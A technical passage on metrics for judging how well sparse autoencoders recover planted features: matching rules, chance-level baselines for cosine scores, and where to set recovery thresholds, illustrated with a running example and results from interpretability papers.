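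To separate duplicates from distinct matches, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a uniqueness score. For each latent they find the closest planted feature, i*(j), and count how many different features appear:

uniqueness = (number of distinct i*(j)) / L

They say that a uniqueness of 1.0 means each latent tracks a different feature. Their benchmark allows this because its recommended SAEs have fewer latents than there are planted features. An oversized dictionary cannot reach 1.0, because the numerator is at most N and uniqueness is therefore at most N/L. In the running example, the latents' closest features are p, c, q, q and c, so uniqueness is 3/5, or 0.60, the maximum for five latents and three features. The maximum is 0.50 for Song and colleagues' oversized experiment and 0.14 for the widest dictionary of Sulam and colleagues, which had 500 entries for 70 planted directions.

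Dividing instead by the smaller of L and N removes the ceiling. For an oversized dictionary, the result is the share of planted features that are the closest match for at least one latent. The running example scores 1.0. Without u1, no latent has p as its closest feature, so the score is 0.67.

Uniqueness requires no minimum similarity for a match, with or without this correction. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to its closest feature counts as much as an exact copy. The score is useful for finding duplicates among latents already known from other evidence to be good matches.

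The table below gives the four scores for five dictionaries, each tested against p, c and q. The "unrelated directions" are at right angles to all three.

| Dictionary | MMCS | MCC | Reverse average | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, u1 to u5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Running example without u1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| p, c, q and two unrelated directions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
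| p, c, q and second copies of p and c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Five copies of q | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

MMCS and MCC give the same score whether surplus latents duplicate a planted feature or mean nothing, because neither kind enters the average. The reverse average does differ, at 1.00 for duplicates and 0.60 for meaningless latents. But it also gives a perfect score to a dictionary of five copies of q, which is missing two of the three planted features, and it barely changes when the experimenter deletes the only exact copy of p.

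An experimenter needs a score in each direction, with MMCS or MCC for the planted features and the reverse average for the latents. Both scores come from the same table, so reporting the second takes almost no extra work.

Readers also need to check whether a score based on activity averages over latents or over planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's mean F1, for example, leaves out planted features that no latent tracks. Deleting u1 from the running example lowers it only from 0.60 to 0.58, although p has lost its best match by direction. They report this average next to MCC, which would average over planted features in an oversized dictionary. A design could then improve on one score and get worse on the other simply because the two cover different sets.

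### Letting several latents share a planted feature

Matching each latent to its closest planted feature lets several latents share a feature, but it also assigns a feature to latents that match none. Two kinds of method handle sharing more carefully.

#### Linking every pair above a threshold

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of social-media posts, compares features from different learned dictionaries by linking every pair whose similarity reaches a threshold, then classifying each connected group of links. A group with one feature on each side is a one-to-one match. A group is a split if one feature in the first dictionary links to several in the second, and a merge if several in the first link to one in the second. If both sides have several features, the Hungarian algorithm selects the main pairs, and the remaining links count as splits or merges.

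With a threshold of 0.7, this method describes the running example sensibly. It matches p with u1 and c with u2, classifies q as split between u3 and u4, and leaves u5 unlinked, which identifies it as surplus.

With a threshold of 0.5, new links from p to u2 and from c to u5 join p, c, u1, u2 and u5 into a single group. The Hungarian algorithm still pairs p with u1 and c with u2, but the leftover link from c to u5 now makes u5, a latent that never fires, look like part of a split. The method describes the structure of a dictionary better than an average does, but its labels depend on the threshold.

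#### Dividing each entry's weight

The other method divides a fixed amount of weight among pairs. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed it for comparing the responses of neurons in networks of different sizes, including artificial networks and brains. In the present setting, each latent has a weight of 1/L to give away, and each planted feature must receive exactly 1/N. If P(i, j) is the weight that passes between feature i and latent j, the score is:

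soft matching score = max over P of Σᵢⱼ P(i, j) s(i, j)

When there are as many latents as features (L = N), the best plan is a one-to-one matching, and the score is the average similarity of its pairs. When the numbers differ, some entries have to split their weight among several matches. Every entry must be matched, so surplus latents always affect the score.

Khosla and Williams support this rule with a counterexample to the alternatives. Two networks have three neurons each and no similarity to one another. A third network has six neurons, including a perfect partner for every neuron in the first two. Nearest-partner matching and one-to-one matching that ignores the surplus both give the large network a similarity of 1 with each small one, which could wrongly suggest that the small networks are alike. Soft matching gives it a similarity of 0.5 with each. Similarly, a six-latent dictionary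 of this kind would get a perfect MMCS against either of two planted feature sets that have nothing in common.

However, soft matching also penalises harmless duplicates. In the running example, u3 and u4 together have 0.40 of the weight, but only 0.33 can go to q, so the remaining 0.07 must go to a feature with which they have no similarity. The score is 0.78, lower than MMCS, MCC or the reverse average. The dictionary with second copies of p and c scores 0.87, although every latent exactly matches a planted feature and every planted feature is matched. Two copies of all three features would score 1.0. The rule therefore measures how evenly the latents are spread over the planted features as well as how closely they match, and an experimenter who does not care about evenness would be penalising dictionaries for something irrelevant.

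Suvorikova and colleagues replace the equal weights with each latent's share of the dictionary's total energy, and choose the pairing that maximises co-activation instead of cosine similarity. Their method compares two trained SAEs, but it works equally well when a planted set of features replaces one of them.

In the running example, the energies before scaling are 1.8 for p and 1.6 for c, compared with 0.9 for u1 and 2.5 for u2. The best plan assigns half of p's energy to u1 and half to u2, all of c's energy to u2, and q's energy equally to u3 and u4. This matches how the features' activity is actually distributed among the latents.

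Suvorikova and colleagues prove the general pattern for two simplified cases. When several latents share a feature's direction and divide up the occasions when it is active, each receives its share of the feature's energy. When a specific latent takes over a fraction φ of a general feature's energy, it receives exactly φ of that feature's weight, provided the two features have proportional sizes whenever they are active together. Both results consider only the features and latents involved. In a full dictionary, the available weight has to be divided among all latents, so the fractions can be less exact.

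Energy weighting solves the problem with duplicates in this example, since u3 and u4 together have only as much energy as q. But it creates two other problems. A dead latent such as u5 has no energy and drops out of the comparison, so the method does not reveal wasted capacity. A rare planted feature has very little energy, so losing it barely changes the total score, even though MMCS would give it the same weight as any other feature.

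Finding the best plan takes more computation than nearest-partner matching. Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty that favours spreading weight out, which makes the plan unique and lets them compute it with Sinkhorn iteration. This procedure repeatedly rescales the plan's rows and columns until they have the required sums. The penalty also puts some weight on every pair with nonzero energy, so a small entry in the plan is not evidence of a relationship.

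### Matching encoders and decoders separately

When a dictionary has more latents than there are planted features, one-to-one matching assigns every feature a latent, even if the best one available is a poor match. One way to detect these forced matches is to run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on decoder cosine similarities and once on encoder cosine similarities, and check whether both runs assign the feature the same latent.

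The check works on the running example without u1. The best matching pairs u2 with p by decoder cosine but with c by encoder cosine, because u2's encoder vector points exactly along c. This disagreement correctly marks the pairing of u2 with p as suspect.

Paulo and Belrose used this check on two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. Encoder and decoder similarity were usually both low where the two matchings disagreed, and higher where they agreed. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both cosines were at least 0.7, and 42% of latents qualified. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which compares SAEs trained on a specialised subject with general-purpose ones, found a similar pattern. Most latents with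 high decoder similarity also had high encoder similarity, and a smaller group had different partners under the two matchings.

Figures from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* show how much the similarity requirement matters. The paper compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, the results were:

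| Training tokens | Both matchings choose the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, the mean decoder cosine of the matched pairs was only 0.454. In one example the paper gives from another SAE design, both matchings paired a latent for medical vocabulary, especially cancer, with one for mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols. The average of their encoder and decoder cosines was between 0.4 and 0.6.

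Some of that agreement may come from how the SAEs were initialised. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier study of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a published collection that used one random seed throughout. They think the study's positive matching results likely depend on that choice. Planted directions do not come from a training run, so shared initialisation cannot explain agreement with them.

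On planted data, the check has other weaknesses. If u3 and u4 are exact duplicates that match q equally well, one matching may choose u3 and the other u4, producing a disagreement when nothing is wrong. The check can also miss absorption. In the full running example, both matchings pair p with u1, although u1 is inactive on half of the occasions when p is present. Agreement is therefore best used as a requirement in addition to a similarity threshold, as Paulo and Belrose use it.

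### When the choice of rule matters little

For SAEs of equal size trained on the same data, nearest-partner and one-to-one matching give almost the same result. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under both rules, and that the proportion counted as shared barely changed. They still prefer one-to-one matching, using the Hungarian algorithm, because nearest-partner matching can send many latents to one counterpart. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, chose nearest-partner matching because it requires much less computation and gives each latent its own result. They report an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two rules match. The reduced computation matters in their main experiment, which compares each latent with those of 95 other SAEs.

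These comparisons do not involve planted features or dictionaries of different sizes, but the reason for the agreement still applies. MMCS and MCC differ only when two or more planted features have the same closest latent. This does not happen when a dictionary has a separate good latent for every planted feature, and adding surplus latents cannot cause it. In the table of five dictionaries, the two scores differ only after u1 is deleted, when u2 is the closest latent to both p and c. A gap between MMCS and MCC is therefore a useful sign that planted features share a closest latent.

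The direction of matching can affect the score far more than the choice between MMCS and MCC. With more latents than planted features, at least L − N latents must share a closest feature with another latent or go unmatched. Whether the score includes these latents can change it from 1.00 to 0.60 for the same dictionary.

Individual pairs can also change without changing the average. Suppose u3 fired on 90% of the occasions when q was active and u4 fired on the other 10%. Both would still have a decoder cosine of 1.0 with q, so the Hungarian algorithm could match either one to q, and MCC would be the same. But the matched latent's firing F1 for q would be 0.95 with u3 and 0.18 with u4.

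## The score that chance alone produces

Even a dictionary of random directions gets an MMCS well above zero, because matching rules search many latents and keep the most similar one. Similarly, the average roll of one die is 3.5, but the average highest roll among ten dice is 5.8. This chance level of MMCS depends mainly on how many dimensions the space has.

### The best cosine among random directions

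The cosine between a planted direction g and a latent whose direction is uniformly random in d dimensions averages 0, because it is as likely to be negative as positive. Its square averages 1/d, because the squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and a random vector favours no axis. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact density of the angle θ between two random directions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). After rescaling, this density is close to a bell curve when d is about five or more.

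For a bell curve with this spread, the probability that one cosine exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among L random latents, the expected number that exceed t is therefore:

L × exp(−dt²/2)

The best cosine lies near the point where this number falls to 1. Solving for t gives:

best cosine ≈ √(2 ln L / d)

If the experimenter takes absolute values, a latent can score highly by pointing either towards g or away from it. That doubles the number of chances, so 2L replaces L:

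best absolute cosine ≈ √(2 ln 2L / d)

The first formula gives 0.40 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the sizes used in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. Both formulas give about 0.16 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions.

These values are somewhat too high, because the approximation exp(−dt²/2) leaves out a factor that makes large cosines rarer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid it by using the exact distribution of the squared cosine of two random directions, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d−1)/2. If F is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that all L absolute cosines are at most x is F(x²) raised to the power L. The mean of the resulting distribution is the exact chance level. For signed cosines with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the corresponding calculation gives 0.35 instead of 0.40.

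The nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.15 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is close to chance. They pushed the directions slightly apart with 100 steps of optimisation, but this changed little, since the exact calculation for purely random directions also gives 0.15. The approximation in their appendix, √(ln N / d), gives only 0.11 because it lacks the factor of 2.

The table shows exact chance levels for the best signed cosine.

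| Random latents (L) | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

In 100 dimensions, having 1,000 times as many latents raises the chance score from 0.25 to 0.42. Having ten times as many dimensions cuts it to about a third. High scores are therefore most likely to arise by chance in small toy models. A score of 0.8 would be impressive in 1,000 dimensions, but with 1,000 latents in ten dimensions it is below chance.

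The formula fails in very low dimensions. It gives a cosine above 1 whenever L is larger than e^(d/2), which is about 150 latents for d = 10. For 16 random latents in a plane, it gives 1.67, while the true average is 0.97. Cai and colleagues prove that in any fixed dimension the smallest angle in a random set shrinks to zero as the set grows, so the chance level approaches 1.

Bal's intervention test used 128 latents in 8 dimensions. If those latents were random directions, the best match for a planted feature would have an average absolute cosine of 0.83, and about 11% of planted features would pass Bal's threshold of 0.90 by chance. In the worse of Bal's two settings, the SAE also recovered 11% of features on average. Trained latents are not random directions, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but a recovery rate of 11% is no evidence that this SAE had learned any feature.

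#### Which count matters for which score

For MMCS, the chance level depends on the number of latents, L, because each planted feature is scored by its best match among all L. Widening a dictionary therefore raises the chance level a little. In the 50-dimensional space of Sulam and colleagues, going from 70 entries to 500 raises it from 0.36 to 0.44 in absolute cosine, so a feature that neither dictionary has learned would appear to improve by 0.08.

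The reverse average matches each latent to the best of the N planted features, so N replaces L in the formula. A leftover latent in an oversized dictionary scores at this chance level instead of zero.

When L is at least N, the chance level of MCC is usually only slightly lower than that of MMCS, because a feature whose closest random latent is matched to another feature has others almost as close. When the dictionary is smaller than the planted set (L < N), MCC averages over latents, and its chance level again depends on N. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark falls in this second case, with a chance level of about 0.15. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports MCCs of 0.56 to 0.79 for SAEs trained on that benchmark, too high to be explained by chance.

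Chance also produces some matches well above the average. With 3,200 random latents and 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, the average best cosine is 0.35, but the highest cosine among all ten million pairs is about 0.5. Cai and colleagues derive the equivalent law for the closest pair within one random set of n directions. To leading order, the pair's squared cosine is about (4 ln n − ln ln n)/d, with a 4 in place of the 2 because the number of pairs grows as n². A threshold for individual features has to allow for these extremes as well as the average.

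### The best correlation among unrelated activations

The same problem affects scores based on activity. A Pearson correlation is also a cosine, between two lists with one number per data vector, so the number of samples, n, takes the place of the number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues show that the correlation between two unrelated records has a spread of about 1/√n, so the chance level of MCC for correlations is of the order:

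√(2 ln L / n)

For 10,000 latents, this chance level is 0.43 with 100 samples, 0.04 with 10,000 and 0.004 with a million. Experimenters can usually generate more planted data with little effort, so they can reduce this level much more easily than the one for cosines.

Joshi and colleagues also measured the effect by scoring random noise against planted factors. The noise got an MCC of about 0.3 with a tenth as many learned codes as samples, about 0.5 with a fifth as many, 0.83 with half as many, and about 0.95 with equal numbers. They conclude that MCC is unreliable when the number of codes exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples.

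The formula from Joshi and colleagues doesn't support that rule at every scale. The values they list beside the measurements are for ten codes, so a ratio of 0.5 means 20 samples and a predicted score of 0.48. With 4,096 latents and 4,096 samples, the ratio is 1 but the formula gives only 0.06. The formula also doesn't explain the measured scores. They attribute the gap to an approximation that is loose for small samples, but for normally distributed records the exact value is even lower than the formula's, about 0.42 for ten codes and 20 samples, so something else in the experiment must have contributed to the measured 0.83. Their more general advice, to report a random encoder's score next to the real one's, does not depend on the formula.

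Sparse activations need such a check more than most data, because the bell curve describes rare events poorly. Suppose a planted feature and 10,000 unrelated latents are each active on 10 of 10,000 data vectors, always with the same activation value. A latent that shares one active vector with the feature has a correlation of about 0.1, and one that shares two has about 0.2. The best of the 10,000 latents will almost certainly share at least one, and about a third of the time it will share two. The chance level is therefore between 0.1 and 0.2, several times the 0.04 the formula gives.

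Chance inflates firing F1 for common features. A latent that fires on every vector has a recall of 1 for every feature, and its precision equals the share f of vectors on which the feature is active. Its F1 is therefore 2f/(1 + f), which is 0.33 for q in the running example and 0.57 for a feature that is active 40% of the time. A single such latent gives every common feature at least a moderate best F1.

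### Two groups of matches

In early work on SAEs, researchers found chance-level matches between real dictionaries. They trained SAEs of several widths on the 128-dimensional activations of a small language model, then looked for each latent's best match in a wider dictionary. The best cosines fell into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Below 0.5, their distribution closely resembled that of the best matches between two dictionaries of random vectors. This is consistent with the exact calculation, which gives an average cosine of 0.33 for the best match among 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions.

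The low group also grew with the width of the dictionary. More than 90% of the latents in the 256-latent dictionary had a close match in a larger one, compared with less than 25% in the 4,096-latent dictionary. A latent with only a chance-level match could be dead, fit noise, or represent something real that the other dictionary missed.

This pattern suggests a way to interpret an average. Suppose that a dictionary has found a share φ of the planted features exactly and has nothing better than a chance match for the others. If c is the chance level, then:

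MMCS = φ + (1 − φ)c

Solving for φ gives a corrected score:

φ = (MMCS − c) / (1 − c)

The rescaled score, (MMCS − chance level) / (1 − chance level), is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect recovery. An MMCS of 0.60 corresponds to recovering 38% of features when the chance level is 0.35, but 56% when it is 0.10. The score can't be read as a share of features if many of them have partial matches, such as the cosine of 0.8 between c and u2 in the running example, but it is still useful for comparing experiments with different chance levels.

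Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026), applied a chance level of this kind to SAEs trained from different random starting points. Liu derived the expected MMCS of random dictionaries from the same extreme-value reasoning, and it matched simulations to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. The first test used a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on an arithmetic task modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 of the SAE's training, when the agreement between dictionaries was still indistinguishable from chance. MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30. Without that random value, a reader might have mistaken the early scores for partial agreement.

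Liu reports higher multiples, 4.3 to 4.7 times random, for a layer of the language model Pythia-410M, but this does not mean that those dictionaries agreed more closely. The chance level in the small transformer is so high that a perfect score would be only 3.3 times random. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and Liu's SAEs had at most about 10,000 latents, which puts the chance level at 0.12 or lower and the MMCS below 0.6. The corrected score is therefore at most about 0.5 for Pythia, compared with 0.61 for the small transformer. Dividing by the chance level favours high-dimensional spaces, whereas the corrected score has the same maximum in any space.

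A score above chance is also limited evidence of what an SAE has learned. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of the run without restarts. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

### Simulating the chance level

A formula covers only the simplest case, in which the latents are independent and uniformly random. Simulation works for any similarity measure and matching rule, provided the experimenter repeats the entire scoring procedure on data with no real relationship between the latents and the true features.

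For activations, the standard method is to shuffle. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a version for comparing whole neural networks, where researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Applied to planted features, it has four steps:

1. Compute the score on the real data.
2. Put the data vectors in a random order for the planted features only, using the same order for all of them. This breaks every link with the latents but preserves how often the features occur together.
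3. Recompute the similarity table, repeat the matching and record the new score.
4. Repeat many times, and take the value that only 5% of the scores exceed as the critical value.

Gröger and colleagues set scores below the critical value to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect score remains 1. The matching has to be repeated after every shuffle, because shuffling one fixed pair at a time would show how similar an average unrelated pair is but miss the gain from choosing the best match. Gröger and colleagues show that this gain can grow as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the same slow growth as in the cosine formula. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure with 500 shuffles per pair of models.

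Correcting for chance can change a conclusion. Earlier studies had reported that neural networks become more alike as they grow. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration largely removed this trend for measures of overall similarity, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

Decoder cosines involve no data vectors to shuffle, so the simplest way to estimate the chance score is to draw L vectors from a standard normal distribution, scale them to unit length and score them as a dictionary. Another way is to score a randomly rotated copy of the learned dictionary. Rotation keeps the angles between latents, so ten copies of one direction still get only one chance of a lucky match. Independent random vectors each get their own chance, which would set the chance level too high for an oversized dictionary with many near-duplicates.

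#### Random directions that follow the data

Using uniformly random directions can also set the chance level too low. Training data often varies much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE can move its latents towards the high-variance directions without finding any individual feature. Suppose the data and the planted directions occupy only 10 of 100 dimensions. A thousand uniformly random latents would still have the table's chance level of 0.32, because a random direction's cosine with a fixed direction has the same distribution wherever the fixed direction lies. A thousand random latents within those 10 dimensions would reach 0.84.

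As a remedy, Korznikov and colleagues, in their work on language models, use 100,000 tokens to estimate the activations' covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data varies in each direction. They then draw vectors from a normal distribution with covariance Σ and scale them to unit length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), which measures how a model's output changes when its activations are pushed in various directions, proposes a related baseline, the difference between two random vectors that match the data's covariance.

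The choice matters most when planted directions overlap. In the condition of *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* where the 16 planted directions typically have a pairwise cosine of 0.7, a latent pointing along their shared component would have a cosine of about 0.84 with each of them. Covariance-matched directions would often lie close to that component, so they would often score close to 0.84 without any information about the individual features. Reporting both chance levels shows how much of an SAE's score comes from following the overall shape of the data and how much comes from finding features.

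#### Random weights as a control

Shuffled activations have a similar limitation, because they represent a latent with no connection to the data, and even an untrained encoder has some. If its vector for one latent happens to have a cosine of 0.35 with a planted direction, that latent will tend to fire more when the feature is active. The stricter control is an SAE with random weights, run on the same data and adjusted to have the same number of active latents.

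*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses this control on Gemma-2-2B. In one test, which predicts properties of a text from a few latents, the trained SAE was 85.8% accurate and the random one 74.4%, so most of the trained SAE's accuracy required no training. The paper also tests an SAE whose decoder directions have been randomly reassigned among its latents. This is a useful control for F1 when the matching uses decoder cosine, because each latent is then tested on some other latent's feature. Reassignment doesn't change MCC based on decoder cosine, which depends only on the set of directions, so it can't serve as a control for that score.

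## Where to set the threshold for "recovered"

Many papers report what share of the planted features an SAE recovered, rather than an average similarity. This requires a recovery threshold, the similarity above which a planted feature counts as found. The threshold has to be above the chance level, but that level is low in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the range of choices is wide. In the running example, the latent closest to c has a cosine of 0.8 with it, so c counts as found at a threshold of 0.7 and as missing at 0.9.

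### What a cosine means in plain quantities

| Cosine | Angle | Squared distance (2 − 2cos) | Share of squared length captured (cos²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.60 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.40 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.20 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.02 | 98% |

The last column shows how much of a planted feature one latent can reconstruct. If the feature has size 1 and the latent has a cosine of t with it, the latent minimizes the error by firing at t, which leaves a squared error of 1 − t². A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts latents that miss about half of the feature's squared length.

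The rest of the latent points somewhere else. Any latent with a cosine of t to a planted direction g has the form

u = t·g + √(1 − t²)·z

where z is a unit vector at right angles to g. At a cosine of 0.8, the z part has length 0.6, three quarters as long as the part along g. The cosine does not depend on what z is. In u2, z is the planted feature p, so the latent mixes two features. If z were instead spread thinly over hundreds of features, the latent would be a blurred copy of c. Both latents have a cosine of 0.8 with c, and no threshold can separate them.

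A dictionary's reconstruction can improve a lot while its directions stay within these limits. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, starting from 73,728 random decoder directions and restricting how far training could move them. With the directions fixed, the SAE explained 43% of the variance in the activations. When each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting point, the figure rose to 69%. Limits of 0.9 and 0.8 gave 73% and 79%, and an unrestricted SAE reached 85%. At a threshold of 0.95, every latent in the SAE with the 0.95 limit would count as a match for its random starting direction, even though the latents together reconstructed the activations far better than the random directions did.

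### Conventions and the reasons for them

Classical dictionary learning uses a strict threshold. In 2006 tests of K-SVD, a widely used learning algorithm, a planted direction counted as found if 1 − |cosine| for the closest learned direction was below 0.01, meaning an absolute cosine above 0.99. This allows an angle of up to about 8 degrees between the two unit vectors and a distance of up to about 0.14, or 14% of their length.

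Later papers kept the 0.99 threshold with little explanation. *ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014), which presents a variant of K-SVD designed to be robust to noise, says that 0.99 ensures near-accurate recovery. *Dictionary learning* (Schnass, 2018) calls it the convention. In Schnass's own tests, the algorithm recovered all 192 planted directions in 128 dimensions even under this strict threshold. The worst-matched direction was typically only 0.03 to 0.04 away from its partner, a cosine above 0.999.

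SAE researchers generally use lower thresholds, between 0.7 and 0.9. Bal used 0.90 for planted features, and Korznikov and colleagues used 0.8 without giving a reason. Paulo and Belrose used 0.7 to compare two trained SAEs, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same value.

Paulo and Belrose justify their cut-off of 0.7 by noting that it separates the cosines between their matched latents into two groups, one high and one low. This is a good argument for their data, but a different dictionary may have its gap elsewhere or none at all. They also print examples of matched latents with machine-written descriptions. In a pair with an average cosine of 0.75, both latents respond to percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. These examples are weak support for the cut-off because Paulo and Belrose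 used different selection rules above and below it. Above 0.7, they picked pairs in which both descriptions scored well, and below 0.7, pairs in which one scored well and the other badly.

A cosine threshold chosen for comparing two SAEs is a looser standard when applied to an SAE and planted features, because only one side of the comparison then has errors. Suppose two SAEs each learn the same feature with a cosine of t to the true direction, and their errors point in unrelated directions. The cosine between their two latents is then about t². A cosine of 0.7 between the SAEs therefore corresponds to about 0.84 between each SAE's latent and the true feature.

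### Preventing one latent from counting for two features

There is also a firmer, geometric reason for a minimum threshold. If the threshold is too low, a single latent that lies between two planted features can be close enough to match both, and a rule that picks the best latent for each feature will count both as found.

Suppose the two planted directions have a cosine of g with each other. The latent that comes closest to both at once lies exactly midway, along g₁ + g₂. The squared length of this sum is 2 + 2g, so after scaling the latent to unit length, its cosine with either feature is:

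(1 + g) / √(2 + 2g) = √((1 + g)/2)

A latent that points midway between two features has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each, where c is the cosine between the features. No latent can have a higher cosine than this with both, so any threshold above this value prevents one latent from counting as a match for both features. The limit is 0.71 for features at right angles and 0.89 for features with a cosine of 0.6.

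| Cosine between two planted features | Threshold must exceed | Where such pairs occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | The running example |
| 0.15 | 0.76 | Typical nearest neighbours among 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions |
| 0.35 | 0.82 | Typical nearest neighbours among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | The closest pairs among those 3,200 directions |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | Planted directions with a strong shared component |

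The third and fourth rows describe Korznikov and colleagues' data. Their threshold of 0.8 is slightly too low to rule out double counting between a typical planted feature and its nearest neighbour. The experimenter knows the planted directions, so they can easily compute the limit for the closest pair before training.

Latents of this kind do arise in training. Schnass planted 48 directions in 32 dimensions, generated vectors with two of them active, and trained dictionaries of 48 entries from ten random starting points. Four runs found 46 directions and six found 44. The missing directions always came in pairs. For each pair, one learned entry lay midway between the two missing directions, and two other entries had converged on the same planted direction. Schnass sketches a proof that training tends to stay in this arrangement once it gets there.

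No two planted directions in that test had an absolute cosine above 0.18, so the midway entries had cosines between 0.71 and 0.77 with both of their features. With a threshold of 0.7, all ten runs would have scored 48 out of 48. A threshold of 0.8 would have exposed the missing directions as well as 0.99. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7 would have caught only half of the missing directions, giving scores of 47 or 46, because each midway entry could still match one of its two features.

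More than two features can share a latent if they overlap strongly. For example, a single latent along the shared component of the 16 overlapping directions described earlier would pass a threshold of 0.8 for all 16.

If the experimenter takes absolute cosines, |g| replaces g in the formula, so the limit is close to 1 for nearly opposite pairs like those in Bal's compression network. One latent can then count for both features in such a pair at any usable threshold, so the experimenter has to keep the cosine's sign.

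Even with a high threshold, several latents can match one planted feature. Two latents that each have a cosine of t with a feature can have a cosine as low as 2t² − 1 with each other. At a threshold of 0.8 this is 0.28, and at 0.71 the two latents can be at right angles, as Schnass points out. An experimenter who looks for duplicates only by comparing latents with each other could miss such a pair.

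### Recall over planted features, precision over latents

A threshold can be applied along either side of the similarity table. Recall is the share of planted features that have a good enough latent, and precision is the share of latents that have a good enough planted feature:

recall(t) = (number of planted features i with maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ t) / N

precision(t) = (number of latents j with maxᵢ s(i, j) ≥ t) / L

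These are different from the precision and recall in firing F1, which describe one latent's behaviour across data vectors. Here the units are whole features and whole latents. For the running example:

| Threshold | Planted features found | Recall | Latents matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

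At a threshold of 0.5, even the dead latent u5 counts as a match for c. At 0.7, u5 no longer counts, but u2 still does. At 0.9, u2 no longer counts either, so c is not recovered.

Adding latents can raise recall while lowering precision. Suppose a dictionary of 100 latents matches 60 of 100 planted features, one latent each, so recall and precision are both 0.60. Another 100 latents are then added, of which 20 match new features and 80 match nothing. Recall rises to 80/100, or 0.80, while precision falls to 80/200, or 0.40. Precision falls whenever the added latents match less often than the existing ones. Reporting only recall would make the wider dictionary look like a clear improvement, although a randomly chosen latent in it is less likely to match a planted feature.

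If all 100 added latents were instead copies of a feature the dictionary already contained, recall would stay at 0.60 and precision would rise to 160/200, or 0.80. To avoid rewarding copies, an experimenter can count matched pairs in a one-to-one matching. With m pairs above the threshold, recall is m/N and precision is m/L. In the running example at a threshold of 0.7, recall is 3/3 and precision is 3/5. Precision then can't exceed N/L, which is also the ceiling of the uniqueness score.

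The limit on double counting also matters for precision. In Schnass's failed runs, a threshold of 0.7 would have given perfect precision and recall, because the duplicates and midway entries all resemble planted features. Above the limit, each recovered feature needs its own latent, so the number of features found cannot exceed the number of latents matched.

### Planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

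The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows that recall can be low even when other measures look good. Earlier tests on planted data had typically used about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions, which is closer to the ratio in SAEs trained on language models. They drew each active feature's size from a log-normal distribution, which kept most sizes fairly close to 1, and activated features independently. All four SAE designs had the correct width and sparsity.

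| Design | Features found, uneven frequencies | Features found, equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | 99.9% |
| BatchTopK | 7–9% | 3 of 3,200 |
| JumpReLU | 7–9% | almost none |
| Matryoshka | 7–9% | almost none |

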